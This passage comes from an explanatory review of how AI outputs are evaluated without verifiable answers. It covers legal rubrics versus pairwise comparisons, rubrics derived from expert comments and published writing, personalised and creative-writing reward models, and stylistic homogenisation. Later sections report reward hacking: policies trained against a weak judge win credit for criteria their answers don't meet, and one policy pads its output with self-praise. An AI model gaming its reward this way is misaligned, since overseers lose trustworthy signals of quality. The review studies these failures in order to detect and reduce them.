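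The rubrics mostly failed to separate the answers. When Yang and colleagues compared answers from different levels on a single criterion, about three-quarters of the comparisons were ties. Removing the penalties from the lawyers' scores made little difference. In a sample of five rubrics, 80% of the items concerned one of the six qualities the researchers had varied, mostly completeness. An intermediate memo may mention the same clauses as an excellent one and earn the same points, even if it analyses them less well.

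All eight AI judges that the researchers tried also identified the higher level more often by comparing answers than by using the rubric. Claude Opus 4.8 was right 89.0% of the time with comparisons and 46.5% with rubrics. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 59.9% and 42.7%. GPT-5.4 struggled partly because it deducted more points from the better answers.

### Did the lawyers prefer quality or length?

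Nagl objects that the prompts used to create the quality levels changed all six qualities together. Real answers also differ in which issues they cover, and rubrics are good at recording those differences. He also points out that nobody had validated the rubrics against graded answers. The result therefore shows that comparisons beat these particular rubrics, but better rubrics might have done much better.

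Yang and colleagues tested part of the first objection by generating answers that were strong in some respects and weak in others. GPT-5.4 still did better with comparisons, by 58% to 45%. But no lawyers judged these mixed answers, and the variation still came from prompts.

Length is a more serious problem. In the original comparisons, the answer from the higher level was longer 99.3% of the time, so someone could have matched the intended order that often by choosing the longer answer without reading either.

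To measure the effect, the researchers kept each excellent answer and had the model write a new good or intermediate one that was longer. Twelve of the original lawyers judged 300 of these altered pairs. They preferred the excellent answer 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3% before the change.

These figures give a rough estimate of how much length matters. Let L be the advantage, in percentage points, that an answer gets from being longer, and Q the advantage that the excellent answer gets from everything else. If length helped the excellent answer before as much as it hurt it afterwards, then

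$$50 + Q + L = 70.3 \qquad 50 + Q - L = 43.7$$

This gives L = 13.3 and Q = 7.0. About two-thirds of the original advantage over chance is therefore associated with length, and if both answers were the same length, the excellent one would win about 57% of the time. This is not far above the 54.2% for rubric scores, though the pairs weren't a random sample and length may have helped the rubric scores too. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 6% to 57% for the share of the advantage not associated with length.

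A preference for length can be reasonable. A longer memo may deal with more exceptions, and the lengthened intermediate answers may have contained more useful analysis than the originals. Still, a policy trained on such preferences would learn that longer is better, with no data on when extra length stops helping.

The most experienced lawyers also agreed least with the intended order. Those with at least 20 years of practice preferred the higher level 55.7% of the time, compared with 74.3% for those with four to seven years. Perhaps senior lawyers care less about length or value qualities that the prompts didn't vary. Either way, an evaluator that recovers the intended order doesn't quite capture expert judgement.

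Comparisons also had no advantage in a study of real exams. Nagl describes how GPT-5 used the professor's rubric to grade 205 student scripts from four American law-school finals. Comparing scripts in pairs with the same rubric brought its grades no closer to the professor's than ordinary rubric scoring did. The professor's grades may favour the rubric because it was the professor's own, but the students' answers varied naturally rather than in response to a prompt.

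The cost of expert judgement depends on how often developers reuse it. Yang and colleagues value the lawyers' 242 hours at about $48,500, although the 11 lawyers from law firms worked for free. At that average rate of $200 an hour, the median rubric score cost about $16 and the median comparison about $6, not including the time spent writing the rubrics. At the median pace, a lawyer could make about 94 comparisons in the three hours that Nagl reports for a single PLawBench item. But an AI judge can apply the finished rubric to millions of answers, while each comparison covers only two, and developers need many comparisons to train a reward model that works on new answers.

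Yang and colleagues didn't train any models, so their results don't show which kind of feedback produces a better policy. They suggest combining the two, such as by having experts read the criteria before they compare answers. A lawyer can at least see from a rubric why one memo scored higher, and Nagl considers such an explanation essential for exams, where students are entitled to reasons.

### Comments on drafts

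Many experts already give reasons as part of their ordinary work. A partner at a law firm might write "cite the section, not just the Act" beside one sentence of a junior colleague's memo. The note applies to that sentence, but it implies a criterion for every memo. Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback-to-Rubrics*, developed a way to recover such criteria from a collection of comments:

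1. A language model reads drafts with the experts' comments and writes a first rubric. Each criterion says when it applies, what to point out, how it differs from similar criteria, and gives examples.
2. A model receives the rubric and a passage that an expert commented on, without the comment. It predicts the comment and lists the criteria it used.
3. A judge compares the prediction with the real comment and gives it a score from 0 to 10, with reasons.
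4. Another model uses these results to revise the rubric, and the process repeats.

Keeping each prediction with its criteria helps the reviser in the last step. If the model predicts "add a citation" where the partner wrote "this case is no longer good law", the reviser can see that the criterion on citations is too broad and add one on whether the cited authority still applies.

Yoshida and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro for both the predictions and the scores. They tested the method on two collections of real comments and seven they built with the help of a language model, including one based on HealthBench.

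| Comments to predict | No rubric | First rubric | Refined rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews of research proposals | 3.00 | 3.21 | 3.42 |
| Reviews of essays | 7.98 | 8.54 | 8.71 |
| Constructed collections, average | 2.16 | 4.31 | 4.60 |

The gains on real comments are small. For research proposals, the total gain of 0.42 is less than the standard deviation of 0.57 between runs without a rubric. The constructed collections show much larger gains, but their comments were generated from rubrics, so there was a rubric to recover. By contrast, a partner's comments may depend on the client, the deadline and who wrote the draft. Most of the improvement came from the first rubric, and several rounds of refinement added little.

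Predicting comments is also easier than judging a whole draft, because the model was told where to comment and didn't have to notice that something was wrong. Experts mostly comment on problems, so a paragraph the partner leaves unmarked may be excellent or merely acceptable, or she may not have read it closely. A rubric based on her comments could teach a policy to avoid her usual complaints without teaching it what she admires. Yoshida and colleagues used their rubrics to predict comments and revise drafts, but didn't test them as a training reward.

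### A hundred graded examples

Experts can also give a grade with their comments, which shows how much a fault matters. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues at the investment company Vanguard (2026) turned about 100 such judgements into a reward. They used it to train a model that rewrites a question before it is used to search a collection of documents.

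For each question and its rewritten version, an expert graded the search results 0, 1 or 2 and explained the grade. The explanations repeatedly covered whether the rewrite kept the meaning, kept important names and numbers, made the question more specific, and was well formed. The researchers turned these four points into criteria with fixed weights. A judge scores each criterion from 0 to 2, and the method halves each score before computing the weighted sum. With equal weights, a rewrite scoring 2, 2, 1 and 1 would get 0.75. The final reward combines this sum with an automatic measure of whether the search found the answer.

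The graded scores are meant to give GRPO fewer groups with identical rewards, from which it learns nothing. If rewards are only 1 or 0 and each of G attempts succeeds with probability p, the chance of such a group is

$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

When rewards are either 1 or 0, eight attempts at a question with a 10% success rate all get the same reward about 43% of the time. Finer scores can still show which failed attempt came closest. In Bansal and colleagues' experiments, rewards differed between attempts in 6.5% of groups with 1-or-0 rewards and in 44% of groups with the combined reward. The combined reward also improved the search results by up to 6% on one measure and 6.7% on another.

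It's unclear how much the experts contributed to this improvement. The automatic part of the reward also changed from success or failure to a graded score, which would create variation even without expert criteria. The researchers tested the method on Natural Questions, a public set of factual questions with known answers, so the policy could learn from a search measure that checks for the correct answer. No such measure exists for a task like writing a condolence letter. The researchers also checked the rubric against held-back grades, but these came from the same sample of about 100 that had supplied its criteria. A fresh sample would show more clearly whether the four criteria capture what the experts care about.

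### Finished work as the standard

Published writing contains a great deal of expert judgement that developers can use without collecting more. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues at Meta (2026) used it to build rubrics for academic papers, stories and Wikipedia articles. They call the method reinforcement learning from expert-aligned rubrics (RL-XAR).

They first showed that ordinary model judges prefer a model's writing to published writing. They took well-written papers, removed one section from each, such as the introduction, and had a model write a replacement of about the same length. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 served as both writers and judges. The judges chose the model's version as the better section in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on which model wrote and which judged. With an ordinary model-written rubric, the model's version scored higher every time.

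Li and colleagues consider this a failure of the judges because they assume the published sections are better. That is plausible for carefully chosen papers, but not for every section of every paper. If the assumption is right, training a policy on these judges would move the policy away from expert writing.

Their solution is to improve the instructions that tell a model how to write rubrics:

1. A model follows the instructions to write a rubric for the missing section, using only the rest of the paper.
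2. A judge scores the published section and the model-written one against the rubric.
3. A second model sees the average gap between the scores and the cases where the model-written section won, and revises the instructions to widen the gap in favour of the published writing.
4. After several rounds, the researchers keep the version with the best gap.

The first trial used 52 sections from 13 papers, with eight papers for revising the instructions and five for checking the results. On those five, the average score rose from 3.4 to 5.0 for the published sections and fell from 7.6 to 2.7 for the model's sections. About three-quarters of the change in the gap between the two averages came from the lower scores for the model's sections.

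The early rubrics listed claims, methods and results that a section should mention, so they rewarded introductions that summarised the whole paper, even though a good author leaves most of that material for later sections. The revised rubrics reward a section for fulfilling its own purpose concisely, with carefully chosen details. An expert might recognise these qualities without thinking to write them down.

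### Training on expert-aligned rubrics

Li and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-27B with GRPO on 2,244 sections from 561 computer-science papers, with 16 attempts per section and a much larger Qwen model as the judge. After the first round of training, they optimised a second set of rubrics to find what still separated the trained model's writing from the published sections, and trained the model on both sets. They optimised a third set and used it only for testing.

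The table shows the scores that GPT-5.6, which wasn't the judge in training, gave sections from other papers. Published sections score 10 on this scale.

| Writer | First rubrics | Second rubrics | Third rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B, before training | 8.1 | 10.4 | 8.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, after training | 11.3 | 10.4 | 9.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 9.4 | 11.2 | 9.6 |
| GPT-5.6 | 8.5 | 11.5 | 9.4 |

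The researchers rank each writer by its lowest score. Their policy comes first with 9.6, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 9.4. The two are level on the third rubrics alone, which are the fairest test because the policy never trained on them. That is still a large improvement for a model of this size.

The second rubrics are less convincing. Every model in the table scores higher on them than the published writing does, which is the error the method is supposed to correct. The researchers built these rubrics to catch faults in the policy after its first round of training, when it scored only 7.0 on them. They seem to reflect that policy's weaknesses rather than a general standard of good writing.

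Only 38 human comparisons support the results. The researchers compared sections that the trained and untrained models wrote for the researchers' own papers, without knowing which model wrote which, and preferred the trained model 16 times to 2. For stories, they preferred it 19 times to 1. Chance is an unlikely explanation, since a fair coin would land heads 16 or more times in 18 tosses less than once in a thousand attempts. But the raters had developed the method themselves, and on papers they objected mainly to the untrained model's habit of summarising the whole paper, which the rubrics also penalise. They also compared two versions of one model, so the ratings show that training helped but not that the trained model writes as well as an expert.

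The method also worked less well on Wikipedia articles than on stories. Training raised the policy's score on articles from 2.7 to 4.0 out of 10, while GPT-5.6 scored 8.9. Li and colleagues think the judge used in training was too weak to tell expert articles from the policy's. The policy's score on stories rose from 2.8 to 8.2, measured with the same kind of rubric that supplied the training reward.

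Learning from finished work also requires finding enough of it. Papers, prize-winning novels and encyclopedia articles are easy to collect, but good condolence letters are mostly private, and no prize or editor has picked out the best.

### Do the rubrics measure quality or human authorship?

The optimisation rewards any difference between the two kinds of writing, whether or not it affects quality. Suppose developers use it on condolence letters. The model begins every letter with "I am so sorry for your loss", while the human writers rarely do. A criterion against that opening would widen the gap, even though Amina might find the sentence comforting. Testing on new letters wouldn't reveal the problem, because the model would begin those the same way.

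Li and colleagues tried to prevent this by telling the revising model to widen the gap for "genuine-quality reasons, not superficial tells". They also limited the length of the instructions so that it couldn't keep adding small criteria. Judges from two companies favour published writing when they use the revised rubrics, so the result doesn't depend on one judge. But both judges could be responding to the same signs of human authorship.

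A better test compares human writers with one another. The researchers sorted papers by writing quality and found that the published sections outscored GPT-5.6's by 1.39 points in the high group, 0.95 in the medium group and 0.37 in the low group. If the rubrics detected only human authorship, these gaps should be about the same, so the rubrics must also measure something else. Even the poorly written papers outscored GPT-5.6, perhaps because weak human authors still choose their material better than the model does, or because the rubrics partly reward human authorship.

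Training moved the policy's style further from that of the published stories. Sentences in the stories averaged 17 words, while the policy's averaged 13 before training and 27 afterwards. The policy also wrote fewer, longer paragraphs after training. Its score on a combined measure of such features, where 1 means a match with the human text, fell from 0.68 to 0.61. The rubrics therefore weren't simply rewarding prose that looks human on the surface, but they also didn't discourage a change that many readers would notice.

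To correct this, Li and colleagues added a program that rewards the policy for matching the original author's sentence lengths, paragraphs and punctuation. The combined measure rose to 0.71, and the rubric score stayed at 8.2. But the program is designed to reward signs of human authorship. Matching a novelist's rate of semicolons doesn't make a story better, and a good story could have a quite different rate.

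To separate quality from authorship more fully, researchers would need examples in which the expert's text is the worse one. A model could reword an excellent published introduction while keeping every choice about what to include, and an expert could deliberately write a poor one. A rubric that measures the quality of those choices should score the reworded introduction higher. Experts could also rank several sections all written by models. If the rubric ranked them similarly, its scores would reflect something experts value, because every section would have the same kind of author.

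## What should an evaluator learn when competent people disagree?

If people disagree because some of them made mistakes, an evaluator should learn the majority verdict. If their tastes differ, the majority verdict is wrong for everyone in the minority, and the evaluator needs to know whose taste applies. Researchers have begun to infer people's tastes from their past ratings, choices and writing, with mostly modest results. Creative writing is the hardest case, and most evaluators tested on it in 2025 did little better than guessing.

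### How disagreement limits accuracy

Suppose several people compare the same two condolence letters, and each independently sides with the majority view 80% of the time. Two of them agree when both side with the majority or both depart from it:

$$0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$$

Two raters therefore agree 68% of the time. An evaluator that always gives the majority view matches a single rater 80% of the time. No evaluator can do better on such data, because nothing about the letters shows when a rater will depart from the majority. An evaluator that gets 75% predicts a rater better than a second person would.

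The same limit applies in training. The lowest average penalty a Bradley–Terry reward model can reach here is 0.50, at a score difference of 1.39. Widening the difference to 3 makes the model look more certain but raises the penalty to 0.65. Using more raters per pair makes the labels steadier. The majority of three raters matches the wider majority 90% of the time, and the majority of five matches it 94%.

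How often two raters agree doesn't reliably indicate the highest score an evaluator can reach. If they agree on 76% of pairs and every pair is equally contentious, the best possible evaluator scores 86%. Raters would also agree on 76% of pairs if half the pairs were unanimous and the other half split opinion 60 to 40, but the best possible score would then be 80%.

### Telling error from taste

Neither an agreement figure nor a reward model's score shows whether raters disagree because they are careless or because they have different, settled tastes. If 80% of a large group always prefer warm letters and 20% always prefer brisk ones, two people picked at random will agree 68% of the time. An evaluator that doesn't know who is judging can predict at most 80% of the group's preferences, but one that knows each person's taste can predict all of them.

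Asking people to judge the same pair again helps tell carelessness from taste. The careless raters will repeat their verdict only 68% of the time, while those with settled tastes will always repeat it. Pointing out an error also helps, because someone who overlooked that a letter names the wrong parent will probably change their mind.

Disagreement that looks like a difference in taste can come from missing context. One rater may imagine that a close friend is writing to Amina, and another that her manager is. A funny story about her father might suit a letter from the friend but not one from the manager. If the raters agree once they know who is writing, the request was incomplete, and the evaluator needs that information too.

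If competent people still disagree after judging again, correcting their mistakes and seeing more context, they probably differ in taste. But a stable preference can also be a bias that many people share, as the lawyers' preference for longer answers in JudgmentBench may have been.

Numerical ratings can also make raters appear to disagree when they don't. Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues point out in *LLM-Rubric* (2025) that people differ in the qualities they like, in how they combine them, and in how they turn the result into a number. Two raters may rank every letter in the same order but give different scores because one rarely gives the top score. Asking them to compare letters instead avoids this problem.

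### Majority, spread or individual

Imagine that ten people rate three replies to someone who is panicking about a presentation:

| Reply | Six people who like sympathy | Four people who like briskness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathetic | 9 | 3 | 6.6 |
| Neutral | 6 | 6 | 6.0 |
| Brisk | 3 | 9 | 5.4 |

If an evaluator learns the majority verdict, it favours the sympathetic reply. Majority verdicts are cheap to collect and cancel out random errors, so they suit questions with a shared standard, such as whether a reply tells a man with chest pain to call an ambulance. Here, though, they would train a policy to give four people in ten a reply they rate 3. Majority labels also treat a 6–4 split the same as a 10–0 vote.

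An evaluator that predicts the spread of verdicts keeps this information. Developers could then choose the neutral reply, which nobody rates below 6, or have the policy ask what kind of help the person wants. But learning the spread takes many ratings. If 73% of people prefer one letter, three raters will all agree about 41% of the time, so three ratings will often miss the disagreement.

Someone must also decide how to turn a spread of ratings into a single reward. Averaging treats everyone equally, but Hashemi and colleagues note that lawyers searching for relevant documents might prefer the highest predicted rating, so that they review every document at least one of them would consider relevant.

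If the evaluator learns each person's verdict, all ten people can get a reply they rate 9. This requires data about each person, and an evaluator that guesses from the groups people belong to will misjudge many of them. Some matters shouldn't depend on taste. A man with chest pain needs to be told to see a doctor, even if he dislikes hearing it. Hashemi and colleagues warn that text fitted to someone's preferences could confirm their biases or mislead them. With a condolence letter, it isn't obvious whose taste should count, because the sender chooses the letter but Amina reads it.

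### Modelling each rater separately

Hashemi and colleagues built an evaluator that predicts individual raters' scores for conversations with a computer-help chatbot. Raters used a scale of 1 to 4 to answer the rubric's nine questions, eight about qualities such as conciseness and one about overall satisfaction. GPT-3.5 answers the same questions, and a small network converts its answers into a prediction for a particular rater. Some of the network's parameters apply to everyone and others to one rater, so it can learn that a certain person cares more about brevity.

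The network learned from 741 ratings that 24 people gave to artificial conversations. For the test, 13 of them held 223 real conversations and rated their own satisfaction.

| Prediction of overall satisfaction | Typical error, in points | Correlation with the ratings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5's own rating | 0.90 | 0.14 |
| The same number every time | 0.82 | – |
| Network without rater-specific parameters | 0.60 | 0.20 |
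| Full network | 0.42 | 0.35 |

Modelling raters separately clearly reduced the error, but the reported errors and correlations are hard to reconcile. If both covered all the ratings together, halving the error of a constant guess would normally require a correlation of about 0.87. Perhaps each correlation covers only one rater's ratings. Much of the gain would then come from learning how generous each rater is, which doesn't show which of two answers that rater prefers.

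They found similar evidence when they gave the network each rater's own answers to the eight detailed questions and had it predict overall satisfaction. Without rater-specific parameters, the correlation between predicted and actual satisfaction was 0.58. Adjusting only for how each person uses the scale raised it to 0.65, and the full network reached 0.72. Differences in how people use the scale account for about half the benefit of modelling them separately when measured by correlation, and nearly all of it when measured by error.

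### Inferring a rubric from someone's history

The raters in Hashemi and colleagues' study scored an average of 31 conversations each, which few users would do. Newer methods use choices people have already made or text they have already written.

*P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents an evaluator that starts with a person's past choices between answers. It describes the person, writes weighted criteria for the current request, and scores the answers. The criteria can change with the situation, since someone may want short answers while driving and livelier ones in casual chat. The reinforcement-learning stage rewards the evaluator for scoring the answer the person chose above the other, and separately for covering preferences the person has stated.

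P-GenRM beat earlier results on personalised tests by an average of 2.31%. Combining several of its scores for a person with scores based on similar users added about 3%. Using similar users helps when someone has little history, but it shifts the scores for a person with unusual tastes towards the group's preferences.

*Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation* (Qiu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces PARL, a system that proposes criteria from several samples of a person's writing and, at its strictest setting, keeps only those that every sample meets. If someone's condolence letters all begin with a memory of the person who died, PARL keeps that criterion, but it drops one based on a joke that appears in a single letter. Reinforcement learning then rewards criteria that score the person's real text above imitations by other models.

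Qiu and colleagues report that the resulting criteria reliably identify text that matches a user's preferences, and that the method generalises across users and tasks. But the method assumes that people want text that resembles their own, and someone may ask for help with a letter because they dislike how they write. Like the rubrics that Li and colleagues derived from published work, these criteria can also identify an author without measuring anything the author values.

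*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that reward models became less accurate when they were given a user's raw profile of past questions. The paper also tries a separate model that first infers from the profile what the user would want an answer to cover.

*Learning to Reason for Multi-Step Retrieval of Personal Context* (2026) goes further and trains a policy on such personal criteria. Qwen2.5-32B scores an answer from 0 to 2 on each thing the user wanted covered, and the rescaled average is the reward. This rewards the policy for covering the right points, but users may still dislike how it covers them.

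### Creative writing

An evaluator can do well on many tests by spotting mistakes. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) introduces WritingPreferenceBench, which tries to remove such mistakes so that the evaluator has to judge on taste alone. It contains 1,200 pairs of texts in English and 600 in Chinese, covering 51 kinds of writing, including poems and eulogies. Twenty language models wrote the texts, and a screening step removed those with serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or clear departures from the request.

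Trained raters then scored the remaining texts from 0 to 3 for creative quality. A pair qualified if at least two of three raters agreed on the better text, the scores differed by at least 1, and the lengths weren't too different. The table gives the percentage of pairs on which each evaluator chose the text the raters preferred.

| Evaluator | Chinese | English |
|---|---|---|
| Four score-only reward models, average | 53.1 | 52.3 |
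| RM-R1, DeepSeek-Qwen version, 7B | 50.3 | 56.8 |
| RM-R1, DeepSeek-Qwen version, 14B | 62.6 | 62.5 |
| RM-R1, Qwen2.5 version, 7B | 73.3 | 81.8 |

The three generative models average about 65% over both languages. The paper contrasts 52.7% for score-only models with 81.8% for generative ones, but 81.8% is one model's result in one language. Fourteen general-purpose language models that were only prompted to choose averaged 53.9%.

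*Beyond Correctness* offers weak evidence for its suggestion that judging taste may require written reasoning. The lowest-scoring version of RM-R1 did worse in both languages than the score-only RM-Mistral-7B, and OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length, was right on only 48.1% of the English pairs. Two of the score-only models also have identical English results in seven of eight genres, so some figures may have been copied into the wrong row.

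The pairs don't isolate taste completely either. In English, the lengths of the preferred texts have a standard deviation of 1,802, compared with 593 for the rejected texts. The two texts in a pair therefore can't always be about the same length, and the differences between them must have a standard deviation of at least 1,200. In Chinese, the median scores were 3 for preferred texts and 1 for rejected ones. Raters could give a 1 for following a rigid template or even for using the wrong language, faults that an evaluator can notice without having much taste.

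The labels also represent a consensus that the raters partly learned during eight hours of training, which included group discussion of cases on which they disagreed. A developer may reasonably want a policy to learn this shared standard, but an evaluator gets no credit on the test for predicting a dissenting rater's judgement.

The paper emphasizes the wide variation between genres. On Chinese poetry, for example, score-only models ranged from 18.2% to 81.8%. Those percentages match 2 and 9 right answers out of 11, so the poetry set probably contains only 11 pairs and the variation may be mostly chance.

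### Training a writer through comparisons

In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) used a pairwise judge to train a policy for creative writing, mainly in Chinese. Like DeepSeek-GRM, the judge writes principles and critiques before it scores the texts; its scores run from 0 to 10. The researchers first trained it to imitate 1,000 judgements by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all from pairs where Claude had picked the preferred text in both orders of presentation. They then trained it with GRPO, giving it the full accuracy reward only if it scored the preferred text at least 2 points higher than the other.

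To turn comparisons into rewards, Jia and colleagues devised Bootstrapped Relative Policy Optimization (BRPO):

1. The policy writes a group of texts, such as 16, for the same request.
2. The software picks one of them at random as the reference.
3. The judge compares the texts with the reference.
4. A text that beats the reference gets an advantage of +1, and any other text gets −1.

Comparing each text with one reference takes about 16 comparisons, instead of the 120 needed to compare every pair. Suppose four letters rank A, B, C and D from best to worst. If B is the reference, only A gets +1, but if C is the reference, both A and B do. Over many draws, better letters win more often. If 13 or more of 16 texts get the same result, the method discards the request, because the reference was probably unusually good or bad. The references come from the current policy, so the standard rises as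 the policy's writing improves.

The researchers compared this method with GRPO and a score-only reward model. They measured accuracy on pairs of texts from their own test of cultural and creative writing.

| Training of Qwen3-32B-Base | Accuracy of the evaluator | WritingBench | In-house writing test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 6.89 | 1.23 |
| Score-only model with GRPO | 64.7% | 8.87 | 2.83 |
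| Pairwise judge with BRPO | 57.5% | 8.29 | 3.84 |

Training with the less accurate evaluator produced the better writer on the in-house test. The policy trained with the score-only model sometimes wrote gibberish, and explanations of its own merits took up 22% of its average output, compared with 4% for the policy trained with the pairwise judge. Jia and colleagues believe WritingBench did not penalise these faults.

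Jia and colleagues changed the evaluator and the algorithm together, so it's unclear which one made the difference. Their in-house scores also come from a reward model, although they report that it agrees well with people. The human evidence is weaker. Starting from a model that already had instruction training, they compared the two methods on 166 requests. People preferred the policy trained with the pairwise judge 28 times and the other 18 times, and had no preference 120 times. If the methods were equally good, chance would produce at least 28 wins in the 46 comparisons where people had a preference about 9% of the time.

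The score-only model was 7 points more accurate than the pairwise judge, which is also evidence against the idea that taste requires written reasoning. It had trained on about 200,000 preference pairs, while the judge used about 10,000. Having enough examples of the relevant taste may matter more than writing reasons.

### Does one learned taste make writing more alike?

Even if an evaluator predicts divided opinion exactly, the policy may still write only for the majority. Say that 73% of people prefer warm letters, which gives warm letters a reward 1 point higher than brisk ones. If training maximises the average reward minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model, the best policy writes the two kinds in the ratio

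$$\frac{P(\text{warm})}{P(\text{brisk})} = \frac{P_0(\text{warm})}{P_0(\text{brisk})}\; e^{(r_{\text{warm}}-r_{\text{brisk}})/\beta}$$

where $P_0$ is the starting model's probability and β is the strength of the penalty. If the starting model writes both kinds equally often and β is 1, 73% of the trained policy's letters are warm, which matches public opinion. If β is 0.25, 98% are warm, and if it is 0.1, nearly all are. GRPO rescales rewards, which changes the exact figures, but a weak penalty still lets a modest majority take over.

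Post-trained models share a recognisable style. In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) had models continue passages of human writing before and after post-training. Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, flagged 9.2% of the continuations from before post-training and 98.5% of those from after it. In 8 of 11 post-trained models, removing a single pattern from the model's internal activity lowered the flagged share by 73 to 98 percentage points.

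In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) asked whether training narrows a model's taste along with its writing. They followed two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, from pretraining through fine-tuning on example answers to training on preference pairs. Each version wrote about 200 very short stories. The researchers then measured how surprising each story was, using the probability that the other family's pretrained model gave to each token.

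Training made OLMo-2's stories 7.0% to 9.2% less surprising per token, and Zephyr's 24% to 25% less. Zephyr's typical token probability rose from about 12% to 21%. Almost all of this change came with fine-tuning on examples, before the models learned from any preference pairs, so learning from preferences is unlikely to be the main cause. However, neither family was trained against an evaluator of creative writing. A model can also tell many different stories in predictable prose, so these figures don't measure how uniform the stories are.

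The models barely changed as judges. Each version judged which story was better in 200 pairs written by the other model family. No trained version's estimated preference for the more predictable story exceeded its pretrained version's by even 1 percentage point. But the study used only ten prompts, so the true increase could be nearly 3 points on an average pair and about 5 on the pairs that differed most.

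When asked which text was more creative, the fine-tuned Zephyr chose a story with its words in random order over the original 87% of the time. The other trained versions mostly chose whichever text came first. All of them passed the test when asked which text was better. A criterion such as "the story is creative" may therefore be useless with a small judge, even though its meaning seems clear to a person.

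Other studies have found that judges do favour predictable text. Nik Khah and Bahreini cite Wataoka and colleagues (2024), whose judges gave easily predicted text higher scores than people did, and Tutone and colleagues (2026), whose judge preferred stories in a typical AI style to less predictable human ones. Similarly, the judges that Li and colleagues tested usually preferred model-written sections of academic papers to the published versions.

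These findings are compatible with Nik Khah and Bahreini's, which concern what training adds to a judge's preferences. A judge can favour predictable text from the start, and OLMo-2 already slightly favoured it after pretraining. Nik Khah and Bahreini also used only stories written by language models, so their experiment doesn't test how a judge chooses between a model's story and a person's.

A preference for predictable writing isn't always a fault. In a follow-up, Nik Khah and Bahreini tried to produce good but less predictable stories by making Zephyr choose unlikely words more often. One of these stories described a river on a map, then said that the river had not existed for centuries. The two researchers read eight pairs of stories without knowing how each story had been made. Four pairs came from this method, and the other four paired Zephyr's ordinary stories with each other. They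 preferred the more predictable story in six of the eight pairs, so a judge that did the same might just be favouring the stories that made more sense.

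## What goes wrong when a model is trained against such an evaluator?

A policy's reward can keep rising after its answers have stopped improving, or even while they get worse. Sometimes the judge credits an answer with something it doesn't contain. A more accurate judge prevents most of these errors. At other times the judge applies the rubric correctly, but the rubric leaves out something that matters. Researchers have several ideas for fixing this, but little evidence yet that any of them works. Almost all the measurements here come from AI judges.

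### Telling improvement from hacking

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at the data company Scale AI studied both problems. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on about 12,500 medical prompts and, separately, on about 19,800 science prompts, using rubrics from RubricHub. They ran each training twice, changing only the judge. The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini, and the strong one was GPT-OSS-120B, which costs much more to run.

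Every 25 training steps, a panel of three models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the policy's answers to 300 test prompts. The panel used the same rubrics and formula as the training judge, so any gap between the two rewards comes from the judges. The panel's grades were not used in training. The table compares the two training judges with the panel's majority verdict on answers from the untrained model.

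| Judge | Agreement, medicine | Criteria wrongly credited, medicine | Agreement, science | Criteria wrongly credited, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 10.3% | 75.8% | 19.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 4.8% | 92.1% | 5.5% |

The panel is an imperfect standard. On a separate set of answers marked by medical and science experts, its members scored 79 to 81 out of 100 for agreement with the experts, about the same as GPT-OSS-120B (80) and higher than GPT-4o-mini (75 to 76). The panel's main advantage is that Mahmoud and colleagues count an error only when all three members reject a criterion.

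They call their main measure the exploitation rate. At each checkpoint, they take the criteria that the training judge now marks as met but didn't 25 steps earlier, and calculate how much of that new credit the whole panel rejects:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\text{weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel judges reject}}{\text{weight of all newly credited criteria}}$$

Suppose the judge newly credits four criteria with weights of 5, 3, 2 and 2, and all three panel judges reject the second and third. The rate is (3 + 2)/12, or 42%. A criterion doesn't count as an error if even one panel judge accepts it, so the measure probably understates the problem.

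### When the judge is wrong

| Subject and judge | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|
| Medicine, weak judge | rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science, weak judge | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine, strong judge | stayed between 15% and 21% |
| Science, strong judge | stayed between 19% and 28% |

With the weak judge, the training reward climbed steeply while the panel's reward rose much less and then levelled off. By the end, about two-thirds of the new credit in medicine was for things that no panel judge could find in the answers. That share rose partly because genuine improvements ran out, which would raise it even if the number of errors stayed the same, but Mahmoud and colleagues report that the number of errors grew as well. When they repeated the medical training with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the share again started near 39% and climbed by about 25 points, so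 a larger policy doesn't avoid the problem.

HealthBench is a more independent check because physicians wrote its criteria, although GPT-4.1 applied them. The untrained model scored 21.4%. With the weak judge, the score peaked at 29.3% at step 200 and fell to 27.7% by step 450, losing about 19% of the gain (the paper reports 25%). With the strong judge, it reached 31.9% and ended at 31.6%. On this test, training too long with the weak judge still left the model well above its starting score.

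Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 of the wrongly credited criteria into three types. The examples below are invented and refer to a reply to the man with chest pain.

| Type of error | Share | Criterion | Reply that the judge wrongly credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts part of a requirement | 36.0% | Tells him to call an ambulance and not to drive himself | "Call an ambulance now." |
| Fills in what the reply never states | 34.6% | Explains that a numb arm can be a sign of a heart attack | "Your symptoms could be serious." |
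| Accepts something merely related | 29.4% | Suggests chewing an aspirin if he isn't allergic | "Take a painkiller such as ibuprofen." |

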